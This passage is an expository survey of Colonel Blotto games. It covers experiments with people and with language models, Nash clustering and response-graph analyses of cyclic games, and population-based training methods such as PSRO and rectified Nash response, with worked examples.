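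The payoffs can match the prediction even if only the stronger player follows the equilibrium, so the match is limited evidence that both players do. If the stronger player uses the equilibrium marginals, the weaker player wins 30% with any division that uses the whole army and sends at most 50 troops to each battlefield.

The players also failed to randomise properly from round to round. Among those who changed opponents, the stronger players sent a battlefield the same force as in the previous round 52% of the time, whereas independent draws from the predicted distribution would repeat about 1% of the time. The weaker players repeated 36% of the time. Independent draws would repeat about 16% of the time for them, and nearly all of those repeats would be zeros.

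These figures fell to 18% and 24% when players faced the same opponent throughout. An opponent who has seen a player's habits before can exploit them more easily. Players who changed opponents also tended to send more troops to a battlefield in the round after they won it. Chowdhury and colleagues called this the "hot box" effect, and it disappeared when opponents stayed the same.

The same participants also played 15 rounds of lottery Blotto, where the equilibrium is to divide the army evenly every time. Here they varied their forces too much. Even in the last five rounds, only 43% of the stronger players' forces and 37% of the weaker players' were exactly the predicted size.

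### Language models as players

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared people with large language models in tournaments with 100 troops and nine battlefields. Players split ties, and whoever won more battlefields won the match. Most of the people were students or graduates who had volunteered online, many of them in science or economics. In the main comparison, 207 troop divisions from people and 207 from 26 models all played one another.

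| | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average battlefields won per match | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Average points from 413 matches | 238 | 175 |
| Entries with more than 11 troops on exactly five battlefields | 48% | 19% |
| Entries with at most 11 troops on every battlefield | 2% | 28% |
| Forces ending in 1 | 19% | 43% |

People took the top ten places. The best entry, (2,22,3,14,22,17,15,4,1), earned 357 points. Like the winner of Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments, it concentrated troops on some battlefields and left a few on the rest.

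Many models stayed close to the even split of about 11 troops per battlefield. More than a quarter of their entries sent no more than 11 troops to any of the nine battlefields, and so used at most 99 of the 100 troops available.

But scores varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the average person's score. Small, older models such as Llama 3.1 8B, with 67 points, pulled the models' average down. The prompt also required models to give their numbers before their explanation, so those without a separate reasoning stage had to choose before they could work anything out. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about those available in late 2026.

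The majority rule affected which divisions did well. People's entries with seven strong battlefields (more than 11 troops each) won 5.6 battlefields per match on average, compared with 4.9 for entries with five. But the entries with five strong battlefields earned about 44 more points, after adjusting for the players' backgrounds. For example, eight 12s and a 4 beat nine 11s by 8–1, but lose 5–4 to (2,16,1,17,23,16,2,22,1), which came second. Dagaev and colleagues interpret five strong battlefields as a sign of four steps of reasoning, but a player could also choose five simply because it is the smallest majority of nine.

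Step-by-step reasoning can also improve a model's play. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2, a 2023 model, was easy to exploit in Blotto and other games when they only asked it for a move. It did better when they repeatedly asked it to respond to its own earlier strategies and used simulated games to choose among the responses.

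## Blotto compared with other games by its cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Chess has cycles too, because some styles of play do well against others, but a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever their styles. Blotto also combines cycles with differences in strength. With ten troops and five battlefields, sending all ten to one battlefield does badly against almost any other division, while the better divisions beat one another in cycles. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind published two ways of measuring such differences between games and used Blotto as a test case for both.

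### Nash clustering on ten divisions

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, introduced Nash clustering, which sorts the strategies of a symmetric zero-sum game into layers:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium and put every pure strategy in its support into the first cluster.
2. Remove those strategies and find an equilibrium of the game that remains. Its support is the second cluster.
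3. Repeat until no strategies are left.

A strategy's place in the sequence measures its strength, and the size of its cluster measures cycling. A strategy that beat all the others would be alone in its cluster.

When a game has several equilibria, the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible across strategies. There is only one such equilibrium, and it gives positive probability to every strategy that any equilibrium uses.

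Blotto(3,3) is small enough to work out by hand. It has ten divisions: (1,1,1), the six orderings of (2,1,0) and the three orderings of (3,0,0). The division (1,1,1) ties with every ordering of (2,1,0) and beats every ordering of (3,0,0). Each ordering of (2,1,0) beats one of the other five, loses to one and ties with three.

Choosing evenly among these seven divisions is an equilibrium. No equilibrium uses (3,0,0), because it loses to (1,1,1), which is an equilibrium strategy. The first cluster therefore has seven members. The three orderings of (3,0,0) tie with one another, so they form the second cluster.

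Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a player restricted to one cluster can at least break even against a player restricted to a weaker one (a comparison called relative population performance). The same is not true of every pair of individual strategies. In Blotto(10,5), (5,5,0,0,0) is in the second-weakest cluster, but it beats (4,4,2,0,0), which is in the strongest, by two battlefields to one.

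### The spinning top

The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that, for games people play for fun, a plot of each cluster's size against its strength will look like a spinning top. The plot is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow at the top. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy games that reward practice and allow several styles of play, and that style matters less among the best players.

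They also proved that many of these games contain very long cycles. In a game with many moves, each strategy can have a number that it encodes in its early moves, so two opposing strategies can identify each other. The rest of their moves can then produce the winner that a preset table lists for that pair. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, some strategies form a cycle of any length up to the number of distinct codes.

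If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, the game has a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, the order in which players fill their own half of the board can carry about 1,000 bits. Tic-Tac-Toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Blotto players cannot send any bits because they move once, at the same time, so the game's cycles must come from the fixed troop budget.

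These coded strategies are absurd ways to play, and their existence doesn't show where most of the cycles are. To find out, Czarnecki and colleagues computed clusters for nine collections of strategies. Eight came from Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and Hex, Go and Quoridor on tiny boards. The ninth consisted of agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. In all nine, the clusters were largest among strategies of middling strength.

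Tic-Tac-Toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so these results depend on samples. For each board game, the researchers used roughly 1,000 search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, including some that tried to lose. Including programs that tried to lose helps produce the narrow bottom. But sampling can't be the whole reason for the shape, because the same shape appeared in a small artificial game where the researchers included all 161 strategies.

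Blotto did not fit this pattern. For Blotto(10,5), they included every division of the troops and reported that the clusters keep growing towards the top. They also tested Blotto(5,3), Blotto(5,5) and Blotto(10,3), and described the results for other sizes as analogous.

### Exact clusters for the four Blotto games

Solving each step exactly gives more uneven results. As in Colonel Lotto, we can ignore the order of the forces, which leaves only 30 divisions to compare in Blotto(10,5).

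| Game | Divisions per cluster, weakest to strongest | Kinds of division per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Blotto(5,3) | 3, 6, 3, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Blotto(5,5) | 5, 40, 30, 51 | 1, 2, 1, 3 |
| Blotto(10,3) | 3, 6, 9, 48 | 1, 1, 2, 10 |
| Blotto(10,5) | 5, 90, 30, 180, 20, 60, 95, 20, 120, 381 | 1, 5, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 12 |

The clusters grow at every step from weakest to strongest only in Blotto(10,3). In Blotto(10,5), the third-strongest cluster has only 20 members, the orderings of (5,2,1,1,1), because this division, when shuffled, beats everything below it on average. Still, the strongest cluster is the largest in all four games, so none has the narrow top that the hypothesis predicts for popular games.

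### Does symmetry explain the heavy top?

Czarnecki and colleagues explain Blotto's shape by its symmetry. Reordering the battlefields doesn't change the game, so they argue that a player must mix evenly over all orderings of a given troop allocation to be unexploitable, and that stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies.

Blotto(5,5) is a counterexample, since one troop on every battlefield is an equilibrium without any mixing. Its strongest cluster nevertheless has 51 members. In Blotto(10,5), a player does have to mix, but three divisions with equal probability are enough:

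(0,2,4,0,4), (2,4,0,2,2), (4,0,2,4,0).

The equilibrium strategies give every battlefield the even-number distribution, which no opponent can beat on average. The strongest cluster has 381 members because it includes every division of troops that appears in any equilibrium.

The last column of the table counts all the orderings of a division as one strategy, which removes the symmetry. The strongest cluster is still the largest in every game, so symmetry can't be the main reason.

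The rule for choosing among equilibria matters more. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy may make the tops heavier than necessary, and that choosing the one with the smallest would make them more pointed. The effect is large in Blotto(3,3). With the smallest entropy, the first cluster contains only (1,1,1). The next two clusters are three-way cycles among the orderings of (2,1,0), and each ordering of (3,0,0) then forms its own cluster.

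| Choice of equilibrium in Blotto(3,3) | Cluster sizes, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Greatest entropy | 3, 7 |
| Smallest entropy | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 |

The second row is a spinning top.

Part of the symmetry argument still holds. If a division of troops belongs to an equilibrium, all its reorderings belong to equilibria too, so clusters chosen by greatest entropy always contain every ordering of each division in them. But this enlarges clusters at every level, including the weakest.

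The top is so heavy mainly because divisions that keep within a certain limit on every battlefield usually do equally well against an equilibrium strategy. In Blotto(10,5) the limit is four troops, and all 381 divisions within it are in the strongest cluster. (Blotto(5,3) is a partial exception. Its limit is three troops, but (2,2,1) is not in the strongest cluster because it loses on average to a shuffled (3,2,0).)

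The size of the top cluster therefore shows how many divisions a player could use in an equilibrium, which may be far more than they need. The difference from the sampled board games is still real, because the researchers also chose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy for those games and found small top clusters.

### Response graphs

The second method needs no equilibrium at all. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, turned each game into a network called a response graph and then simplified it. For a symmetric two-player game, the steps are:

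1. Draw a point for each strategy, with an arrow from it to every strategy that beats it. Tied strategies get arrows of half weight in both directions.
2. Compare strategies by their arrows. Two strategies are similar if they lose to the same opponents and beat the same opponents.
3. Place similar strategies close together and divide them into groups.
4. Merge each group into a single point, and add up the weights of the arrows between groups.

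The last step is called contracting the graph. For example, if we add a second Rock to rock-paper-scissors, the two Rocks have identical arrows, so they merge, which leaves the original three-way cycle.

The contracted graphs of Blotto(5,3) and Blotto(10,3) are very similar, although the first game has 21 divisions and the second has 66. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute the cycles to the different orderings of the same forces. The two games also look alike because doubling every force in a Blotto(5,3) division gives a Blotto(10,3) division and doesn't change who wins any battlefield, so the larger game contains an exact copy of the smaller one. For instance, (3,2,0), (0,3,2) and (2,0,3) form a cycle in Blotto(5,3), and (6,4,0), (0,6,4) and (4,0,6) form the same cycle in Blotto(10,3).

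Omidshafiei and colleagues compared many games by reducing each response graph to a short list of numbers. These included the number of three-way cycles, statistics on how many arrows enter and leave each point, and a measure of how widely play would spread if players kept moving along the arrows. They adjusted the numbers for game size and plotted the games on a two-dimensional map.

All the Blotto games, from Blotto(5,3) to Blotto(10,5), were close together. Tic-Tac-Toe, Hex and Connect Four formed another group, and games with a clear ranking of strategies were elsewhere. Rock-paper-scissors was in a separate group from Blotto, near the disc game, a continuous version of it. Without the adjustment for size, the groups were much less clear.

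The map was fairly stable when the researchers discarded a random half of each game's strategies, although Blotto and the disc game moved more than most. When they instead added 100 random mixed strategies to each game, Blotto moved towards rock-paper-scissors. The choice of strategies can matter much more than this in other games. Seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo formed a ranking with no cycles, while a broad sample of strategies for Go on a 3×3 board was strongly cyclic.

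### Similar cycles with different equilibria

Games that are close together on this map can have very different solutions. Blotto(10,5) contains a doubled copy of Blotto(5,5), just as Blotto(10,3) contains one of Blotto(5,3). The division (1,1,1,1,1) is safe in Blotto(5,5), but its double, (2,2,2,2,2), loses to (3,3,3,1,0) in Blotto(10,5). That winning division has no counterpart in the smaller game because it includes odd forces.

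The same happens with three battlefields. Shuffling (3,2,0) is an equilibrium strategy in Blotto(5,3), but a shuffled (6,4,0) loses to (7,2,1) by an average of a third of a battlefield. The larger game keeps the old cycles, but its extra ways to divide troops give opponents new ways to exploit the old equilibrium.

The response graph also leaves out margins. With five battlefields, a 3–2 win and a 4–1 win produce the same arrow, although they count differently towards the equilibrium. The numbers behind the map cover all the divisions in a game, including many that no equilibrium uses. The map is therefore a guide to how cyclic a game is as a whole, not to which divisions a player should mix.

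Omidshafiei and colleagues found that games with more three-way cycles for their size tended to take more rounds to solve by double oracle, a method that repeatedly adds best responses to a growing set of strategies.

### Later measures of the same cycles

Strang, Sewell and colleagues studied a much larger game, with 75 troops and three battlefields, in *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022). They broke the table of results between troop divisions into a sum of disc games. Each disc game places the divisions on a plane, where a division beats those less than half a turn around the origin from it in one direction and loses to those in the other.

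In Blotto, 75 troops can be divided in 2,926 ways, but three disc games reproduced about 80% of the structure of the results, and 12 reproduced at least 95%. According to Strang and colleagues, the number of disc games needed levels off as troops are added, approaching the number needed when troops are divisible. This supports the finding that games with three battlefields and different numbers of troops have similar cycles.

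Their analysis also found a cycle that does not depend on reordering. Divisions that concentrate on one battlefield, such as (70,0,5), beat those that concentrate on two, such as (38,37,0). Those beat the even split, (25,25,25), which in turn beats (70,0,5). A second kind of cycle comes from reordering, with high, medium and low forces rotating among the battlefields, as in (50,25,0), (25,0,50) and (0,50,25). The two kinds were equally important in the results.

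Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), two of whom had worked on Nash clustering, reused the tables of results from that work in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. They also wrote games as sums of disc games, and proved that at most one disc game in such a sum can be transitive. They call the whole game transitive if its largest disc game is transitive.

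In a test that hid 20% of the results, Elo ratings, which give each strategy a single number for its strength, predicted the hidden results less accurately than disc games did. The gap was largest for cyclic games such as Blotto. This confirms, without relying on a choice of equilibrium, that Blotto is unusually cyclic.

Bertrand and colleagues also suggest using the number of Nash clusters to measure how transitive a game is. If every strategy had a clear rank, Blotto(10,5) would have 1,001 clusters, but it has ten. The number of clusters also depends on which equilibrium is used to form them. Blotto(3,3) has two clusters when the equilibrium with the greatest entropy is used and six when the one with the smallest is used.

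*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the transitive and cyclic parts of the results directly. One way to separate them is to treat the difference between two strategies' average scores as the transitive part of their result, and the rest as cyclic. With this split, the cyclic part makes up 72% of the total squared score in Blotto(3,3).

Other researchers have tested the spinning top hypothesis on games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used over a billion records of online games. Nash clusters were largest, and three-way cycles most numerous, at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

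The chess result is weaker evidence than it might seem from the number of games. Each "strategy" was a band of ratings, which can include many styles of play. Where two bands had no games between them, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by Elo ratings. Those predictions contain no cycles, so they may have made play at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are fewer players, look more transitive than it is.

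They also repeated an experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues on how cycles affect learning. In the experiment, a population of strategies repeatedly replaces its oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beats the population on average. In both studies, small populations cycled, while large enough ones usually reached the strongest strategies. For chess, 50 strategies were enough, and few clusters were much larger. But the population size needed did not always match the size of the largest cluster, because including one whole cluster guarantees progress only at that step.

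## Training populations with 10 troops and three battlefields

The simplest form of self-play has a population of one because it keeps only the latest strategy. An agent trains until it beats its current version, the improved agent replaces the old one, and the process repeats. This has worked very well in chess and Go, where an agent that beats its predecessor usually beats the earlier versions too. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on this pattern and can cycle through strategies without improving overall when the pattern doesn't hold.

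In Blotto(6,3), an agent training by self-play can start with (2,2,2), replace it with (3,3,0), then (4,1,1), and then return to (2,2,2). Each new division is a best response to the last, because it wins by 2–1, the largest margin possible here. Several divisions are often equally good responses, so the agent can take other paths, but an opponent can always beat its latest division by 2–1.

### Policy-space response oracles

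Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keeps all the agents it has trained. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method at DeepMind. For a symmetric game such as Blotto with equal armies, it can use one population for both players:

1. Play every agent in the population against every other, and record the average scores in a payoff table.
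2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which players can choose only these agents.
3. Train a new agent to score as highly as possible against that equilibrium.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

The "oracle" is the method that supplies the new agent in step 3. It can be an exact search for the best response in a small game, but in a large game it is usually reinforcement learning, which improves an agent by trial and error and finds only an approximate best response.

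With an exact oracle, this procedure is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003. It stops when no strategy in the whole game can beat the population's equilibrium, which is then also an equilibrium of the whole game. The algorithm must eventually stop because a finite game has finitely many strategies to add.

The table shows four rounds on Blotto(6,3), starting from the even split. Where several best responses are equally good, it shows one of them.

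| Round | Equilibrium of the current population | Best response added | Its average score |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | 1 |
| 2 | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | 1 |
| 3 | (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), one third each | (0,4,2) | 2/3 |
| 4 | (0,4,2), or a mixture of it with up to half (2,2,2) | (3,0,3) | 1 |

The first two rounds are the same as in self-play. In the third, PSRO still has all three divisions and can mix them, which lowers the exploitability from 1 to 2/3.

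The next payoff table explains the fourth round. Each row gives a division's score against the others.

| | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | (0,4,2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (2,2,2) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3,3,0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (4,1,1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0,4,2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new division beats two members of the old cycle and ties the third. The population's equilibrium therefore drops (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), and (3,0,3) beats everything that is left. Exploitability rises back to 1, even though the population has grown. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues note in their 2024 survey of the method, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that in the worst case exploitability can keep rising until the last round. The old mixture, whose exploitability is 2/3, is still available, but step 2 no longer produces it. Anytime PSRO, a 2022 variant, instead trains against the population mixture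 that is least exploitable in the whole game.

When several best responses tie, the one PSRO happens to pick can greatly affect how many agents it trains. If PSRO starts with (0,2,4), it can add (2,4,0) and then (4,0,2). Playing these three with equal probability is an equilibrium of Blotto(6,3), so the algorithm stops after training two new agents, without adding any of the other 25 divisions.

At the other extreme, Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle may have to add every strategy in the game. This is unavoidable in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three strategies. But double oracle can also be slow when the equilibrium is simple. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes games with a number of states proportional to k and an equilibrium that mixes just two strategies per player. If ties are resolved badly,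 double oracle takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, which is over half a million when k = 20.

PSRO becomes a different method if step 3 uses a different mixture of opponents:

| Opponents for the new agent | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The latest agent only | Self-play |
| All agents in the population, equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the population | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues also tried mixtures between these. They gave every agent in the population at least a small probability, because an agent trained only against an equilibrium may play badly against opponents the equilibrium leaves out.

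### Gamescapes, relative performance and effective diversity

If no single agent is best, the goal of training is unclear. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed growing a population of agents that covers as much of the game as possible, and they defined three tools for evaluating such a population.

Let φ(v, w) be agent v's score against agent w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). For a population P of agents w₁, …, wₙ, the payoff table has the entry φ(wᵢ, wⱼ) in row i and column j. The gamescape of P is the set of all weighted averages of the rows:

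G(P) = {p₁ × row 1 + … + pₙ × row n}, where the weights pᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Each point of the gamescape gives one mixture of agents' scores against every member of the population. For (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), the rows of scores are (0,−1,1), (1,0,−1) and (−1,1,0). These rows are the corners of a triangle, and the equal mixture scores (0,0,0), which is its centre. If each agent had a fixed strength and scores were differences in strength, the gamescape would be a line. Adding a second copy of an existing agent changes neither shape.

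A new agent that beats the population's equilibrium always enlarges the gamescape, because a mixture of the existing agents could at best tie with that equilibrium. Each successful round of PSRO therefore enlarges the gamescape, even when exploitability rises.

The second tool, relative population performance, compares two populations. One player chooses from P and the other from Q, and the measure is the value of that game. If p and q are equilibrium strategies, it is

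v(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(wᵢ, uⱼ),

where the uⱼ are the agents in Q. Adding agents to P can never lower this number, because a player can ignore the new options. For the same reason, a population always does at least as well as any one of its own members. The three divisions in the triangle beat (3,3,0) on its own by a full point, because the player choosing from the three can always answer with (4,1,1).

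Effective diversity measures how much the agents in a population's equilibrium beat one another:

d(P) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0).

Here p is the population's equilibrium, and Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the greatest entropy. Only wins count, and agents outside the equilibrium contribute nothing, so agents that lose in unusual ways do not add diversity. If one agent beats all the others, the effective diversity is zero.

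In the triangle, each division has probability 1/3 and there are three winning pairings, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. After PSRO adds (0,4,2), the equilibrium uses only divisions that tie with each other, so d falls to zero. The unbeatable mixture of (0,2,4), (2,4,0) and (4,0,2) has d = 1/3, the same as the triangle, even though an opponent can exploit the triangle for 2/3. Effective diversity therefore does not show how close a population is to solving the game.

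### Training against the opponents an agent already beats

PSRO stops once a population contains an equilibrium of the whole game, even if there is more to learn. In Blotto(3,3), it stops immediately if the first agent plays (1,1,1). No other division beats (1,1,1), but it only ties with (2,1,0), which a player who had learned (0,2,1) could beat.

Rectified Nash response, the new algorithm in the 2019 paper, is meant to keep the population growing in useful directions. It trains one new agent for each agent in the population's equilibrium. The new agent trains against the equilibrium agents that the existing agent beats or ties, in proportion to their equilibrium probabilities. Balduzzi and colleagues say this encourages agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

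Here is one round with the same three divisions, which are equally likely in their equilibrium:

| Existing agent | Opponents for training | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| (2,2,2) | (2,2,2) and (4,1,1) | (0,3,3) | 1 |
| (3,3,0) | (3,3,0) and (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) itself, among others | 1/2 |
| (4,1,1) | (4,1,1) and (3,3,0) | (0,4,2) | 1 |

The round adds (0,3,3) and (0,4,2), the only two best responses to the equilibrium as a whole. Ordinary PSRO would have added just one of them, but with one training run instead of the three that the rectified method needs. The rectified method is also no closer to a solution after this round, because the equilibrium of the enlarged population uses only the two new divisions, and (1,1,4) beats both.

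Balduzzi and colleagues leave out the opponents that beat an agent because, they argue, working on weaknesses makes agents more alike. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock against paper would push it towards scissors, and training paper against scissors would push it towards rock. If agents can change gradually, this shrinks the triangle formed by the three. Training each agent against the one it beats makes the triangle larger.

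### The 2019 experiment

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithms on Blotto with ten troops and three battlefields. The player who won more battlefields won the game, which at this size is equivalent to scoring the game by battlefields won minus battlefields lost.

Each agent produced three numbers. A softmax function raised e to the power of each number and divided each result by their total, giving three positive shares that add up to 1. The experimenters then multiplied the shares by ten and converted the results to whole numbers that add up to ten. For example, outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0 give shares of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which become the troop allocation (5,3,2).

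A tiny change in an agent's outputs usually leaves its division of troops unchanged, so the score provides no gradient for training the agent. The oracle was therefore maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that does not need one. The experiment covered 1,000 games and compared four ways of choosing training opponents: self-play, the whole population equally, the population's equilibrium, and the rectified method.

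The experimenters counted calls to the oracle to compare the methods at equal amounts of computation. This count includes the extra training runs that the rectified method needs in each round, but not the computation needed to fill in the payoff table, which grows with the square of the population size.

The rectified method had a positive relative population performance against each of the other three methods over a wide range of budgets. Training against the equilibrium and training against the whole population gave similar results, and self-play performed worst.

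But Balduzzi and colleagues had compared a single agent, the last one self-play produced, with whole populations. When they kept every agent self-play had produced along the way, self-play slightly outperformed both training against the equilibrium and training against the whole population. They called this surprising and did not explain it.

The Blotto(6,3) example suggests a reason. Self-play that cycles through (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) never improves its latest agent, but it visits the same three divisions that PSRO collects in its first two rounds. A player who keeps all three can mix them as well as PSRO does. Much of self-play's poor result in the first comparison may therefore be due to discarding old agents rather than training against the wrong opponents.

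Results from the paper's second test game, differentiable Lotto, fit the theory better. In this game, players place weighted servers on a plane to attract nine customers, and small changes in position produce small changes in score. Self-play still came last even when the experimenters kept all its agents, though by a smaller margin. The rectified method was the only one that enlarged the gamescape in every round.

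### A game in which the rectified method stops too early

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, found that the rectified method fails on a game with only four strategies. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of the others by 2/5. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, call it RPS-X.

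| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| X | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

Suppose the population starts with only rock, so always playing rock is its equilibrium. The best response to rock is paper, and the best response to paper is scissors. Once both are added, the population's equilibrium is to play each one third of the time.

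Rock beats scissors and ties with itself, so the rectified method trains rock's successor against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Playing rock again scores 1/2 against this mixture, while X scores only 2/5. The same is true of paper and scissors, each against its own mixture. No new agent does better than the one it would replace, so the method stops with a population that X beats every time. Ordinary PSRO trains against all three at once. Rock, paper and scissors each average zero against that mixture, so it finds X immediately.

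The counterexample fails under the formula that Balduzzi and colleagues print, which keeps all the equilibrium agents as opponents and counts the new agent's losses as zero. X would then score 2/5 and rock only 1/3, so the method would find X. But if X won by 0.3 instead of 0.4, rock would score higher and the method would again stop without X.

The problem also appears outside specially built examples. McAleer and colleagues generated random symmetric games with 60 strategies and found that the rectified method rarely came close to an equilibrium. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, had earlier seen it fail in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. The rectified method was designed for symmetric games, but the two players in poker have different roles. McAleer and colleagues removed this difference in Leduc poker, another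 small version, by training agents that could take either role, and the method still failed to reach low exploitability.

Perez Nieves and colleagues also question the decision to ignore weaknesses. They note that AlphaStar's developers found overcoming weaknesses more important than amplifying strengths when training agents for StarCraft. Training a weak agent can also lead to a stronger one, which a method that trains only the current winners may never produce.

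### What a game with 66 pure strategies can test

Blotto(10,3) can be solved exactly without machine learning. One solution is to choose (7,3,0), (6,4,0), (6,2,2) or (5,4,1) with equal probability and assign the three numbers to the battlefields in random order. Each battlefield then receives 0, 2, 4 or 6 troops with probability 1/6 each, and 1, 3, 5 or 7 with probability 1/12 each. Each of the first seven troops sent to a battlefield adds 1/4 to the opponent's expected score, and further troops add less, so an opponent with ten troops can at best break even.

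A game with a known solution is useful for testing a learning method. With 10 troops and three battlefields, an experimenter can find the exact exploitability of any population's equilibrium by trying all 66 replies. In larger games, a weak oracle can miss the best reply and make a population look less exploitable than it is.

Balduzzi and colleagues reported relative population performance instead, and the two measures can rank populations differently. In the Blotto(6,3) example, the population of four divisions beats the population of three by 1/3 on average. But an opponent who can use any division gains 1 against the larger population's equilibrium and 2/3 against the smaller one's. The positive results for the rectified method therefore show that its populations beat the others, but they don't show that its populations were closer to an equilibrium.

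PSRO was designed for games with too many strategies to list, such as StarCraft or large card games, where training one good response may take days. This Blotto game has only 66 possible divisions, so a population could contain all of them, and an exact oracle would need only 66 comparisons. Blotto agents also make a single decision without observing anything, so the experiment could not test whether they learn skills that carry over to new situations or whether each new agent has to relearn the basics.

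The experiment is better evidence about which opponents to train against. But the oracle was approximate, so some of the differences may reflect how well the learning method worked against each set of opponents. Self-play that kept all its agents also did well, which is another reason not to treat the results as a general ranking of the methods.

### What followed

The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since proposed other measures of diversity, but much of the later work on PSRO changed how it trains agents or chooses which to add. McAleer and colleagues sped up PSRO by training several agents in parallel, each against the unfinished agents before it. In 2020, their version won 71% of its games against four existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

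Some training methods choose the mixture to train against using only the population's own payoff table. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any such method and any number of strategies N, there is a symmetric game in which the method either misses the equilibrium or has to add every strategy. This can happen even if the equilibrium uses only one strategy and a better-informed method would find it in three rounds.

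The alternative method trains several candidate agents and estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each one. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the best response found while testing it. In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, the final population had an estimated exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO that trains against the population's equilibrium. Both used about 154 million steps of play.

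*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) studies methods that adjust the population's mixture a little after each round of play. Earlier versions reset the mixture to equal probabilities whenever a new strategy was added. The paper's version instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start. This weight can be calculated from the opponent's average past play, without replaying any games.

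Self-play has also regained support. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared learning methods in over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. PSRO and three other specialised methods did not outperform general-purpose reinforcement learning in self-play. The successful methods reward an agent for keeping some randomness in its play and limit how much it changes in each update. This can stop an agent from jumping from one predictable strategy to the next, as the simple learner does with (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1). The study did not test Blotto, but hidden moves in its five games also require players to be unpredictable.

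## Later measures of diversity and whether they improve play

A varied population of agents may contain a mixture that is hard to exploit, or an agent that takes full advantage of a weak opponent. It may also cover many styles of play, which makes it a good set of opponents for training and testing other agents.

These aims can conflict. In Blotto(6,3), no opponent can exploit a player who chooses among (0,2,4), (2,4,0) and (4,0,2) with equal probability. But this player beats someone who always sends (6,0,0) by only a third of a battlefield on average. Always playing (0,3,3) would beat that opponent by a full battlefield, but would lose by one to (1,1,4).

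### Expected cardinality

Effective diversity counts only the agents in a population's equilibrium. In 2021, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues proposed expected cardinality, which includes every agent in the population. It treats each agent's scores against a set of opponents as a vector and measures how much these vectors differ in direction.

Take three agents in Blotto(10,3) and their scores against three opponents:

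| Agent | Against (6,4,0) | Against (0,6,4) | Against (4,0,6) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (5,5,0) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (5,4,1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (0,5,5) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

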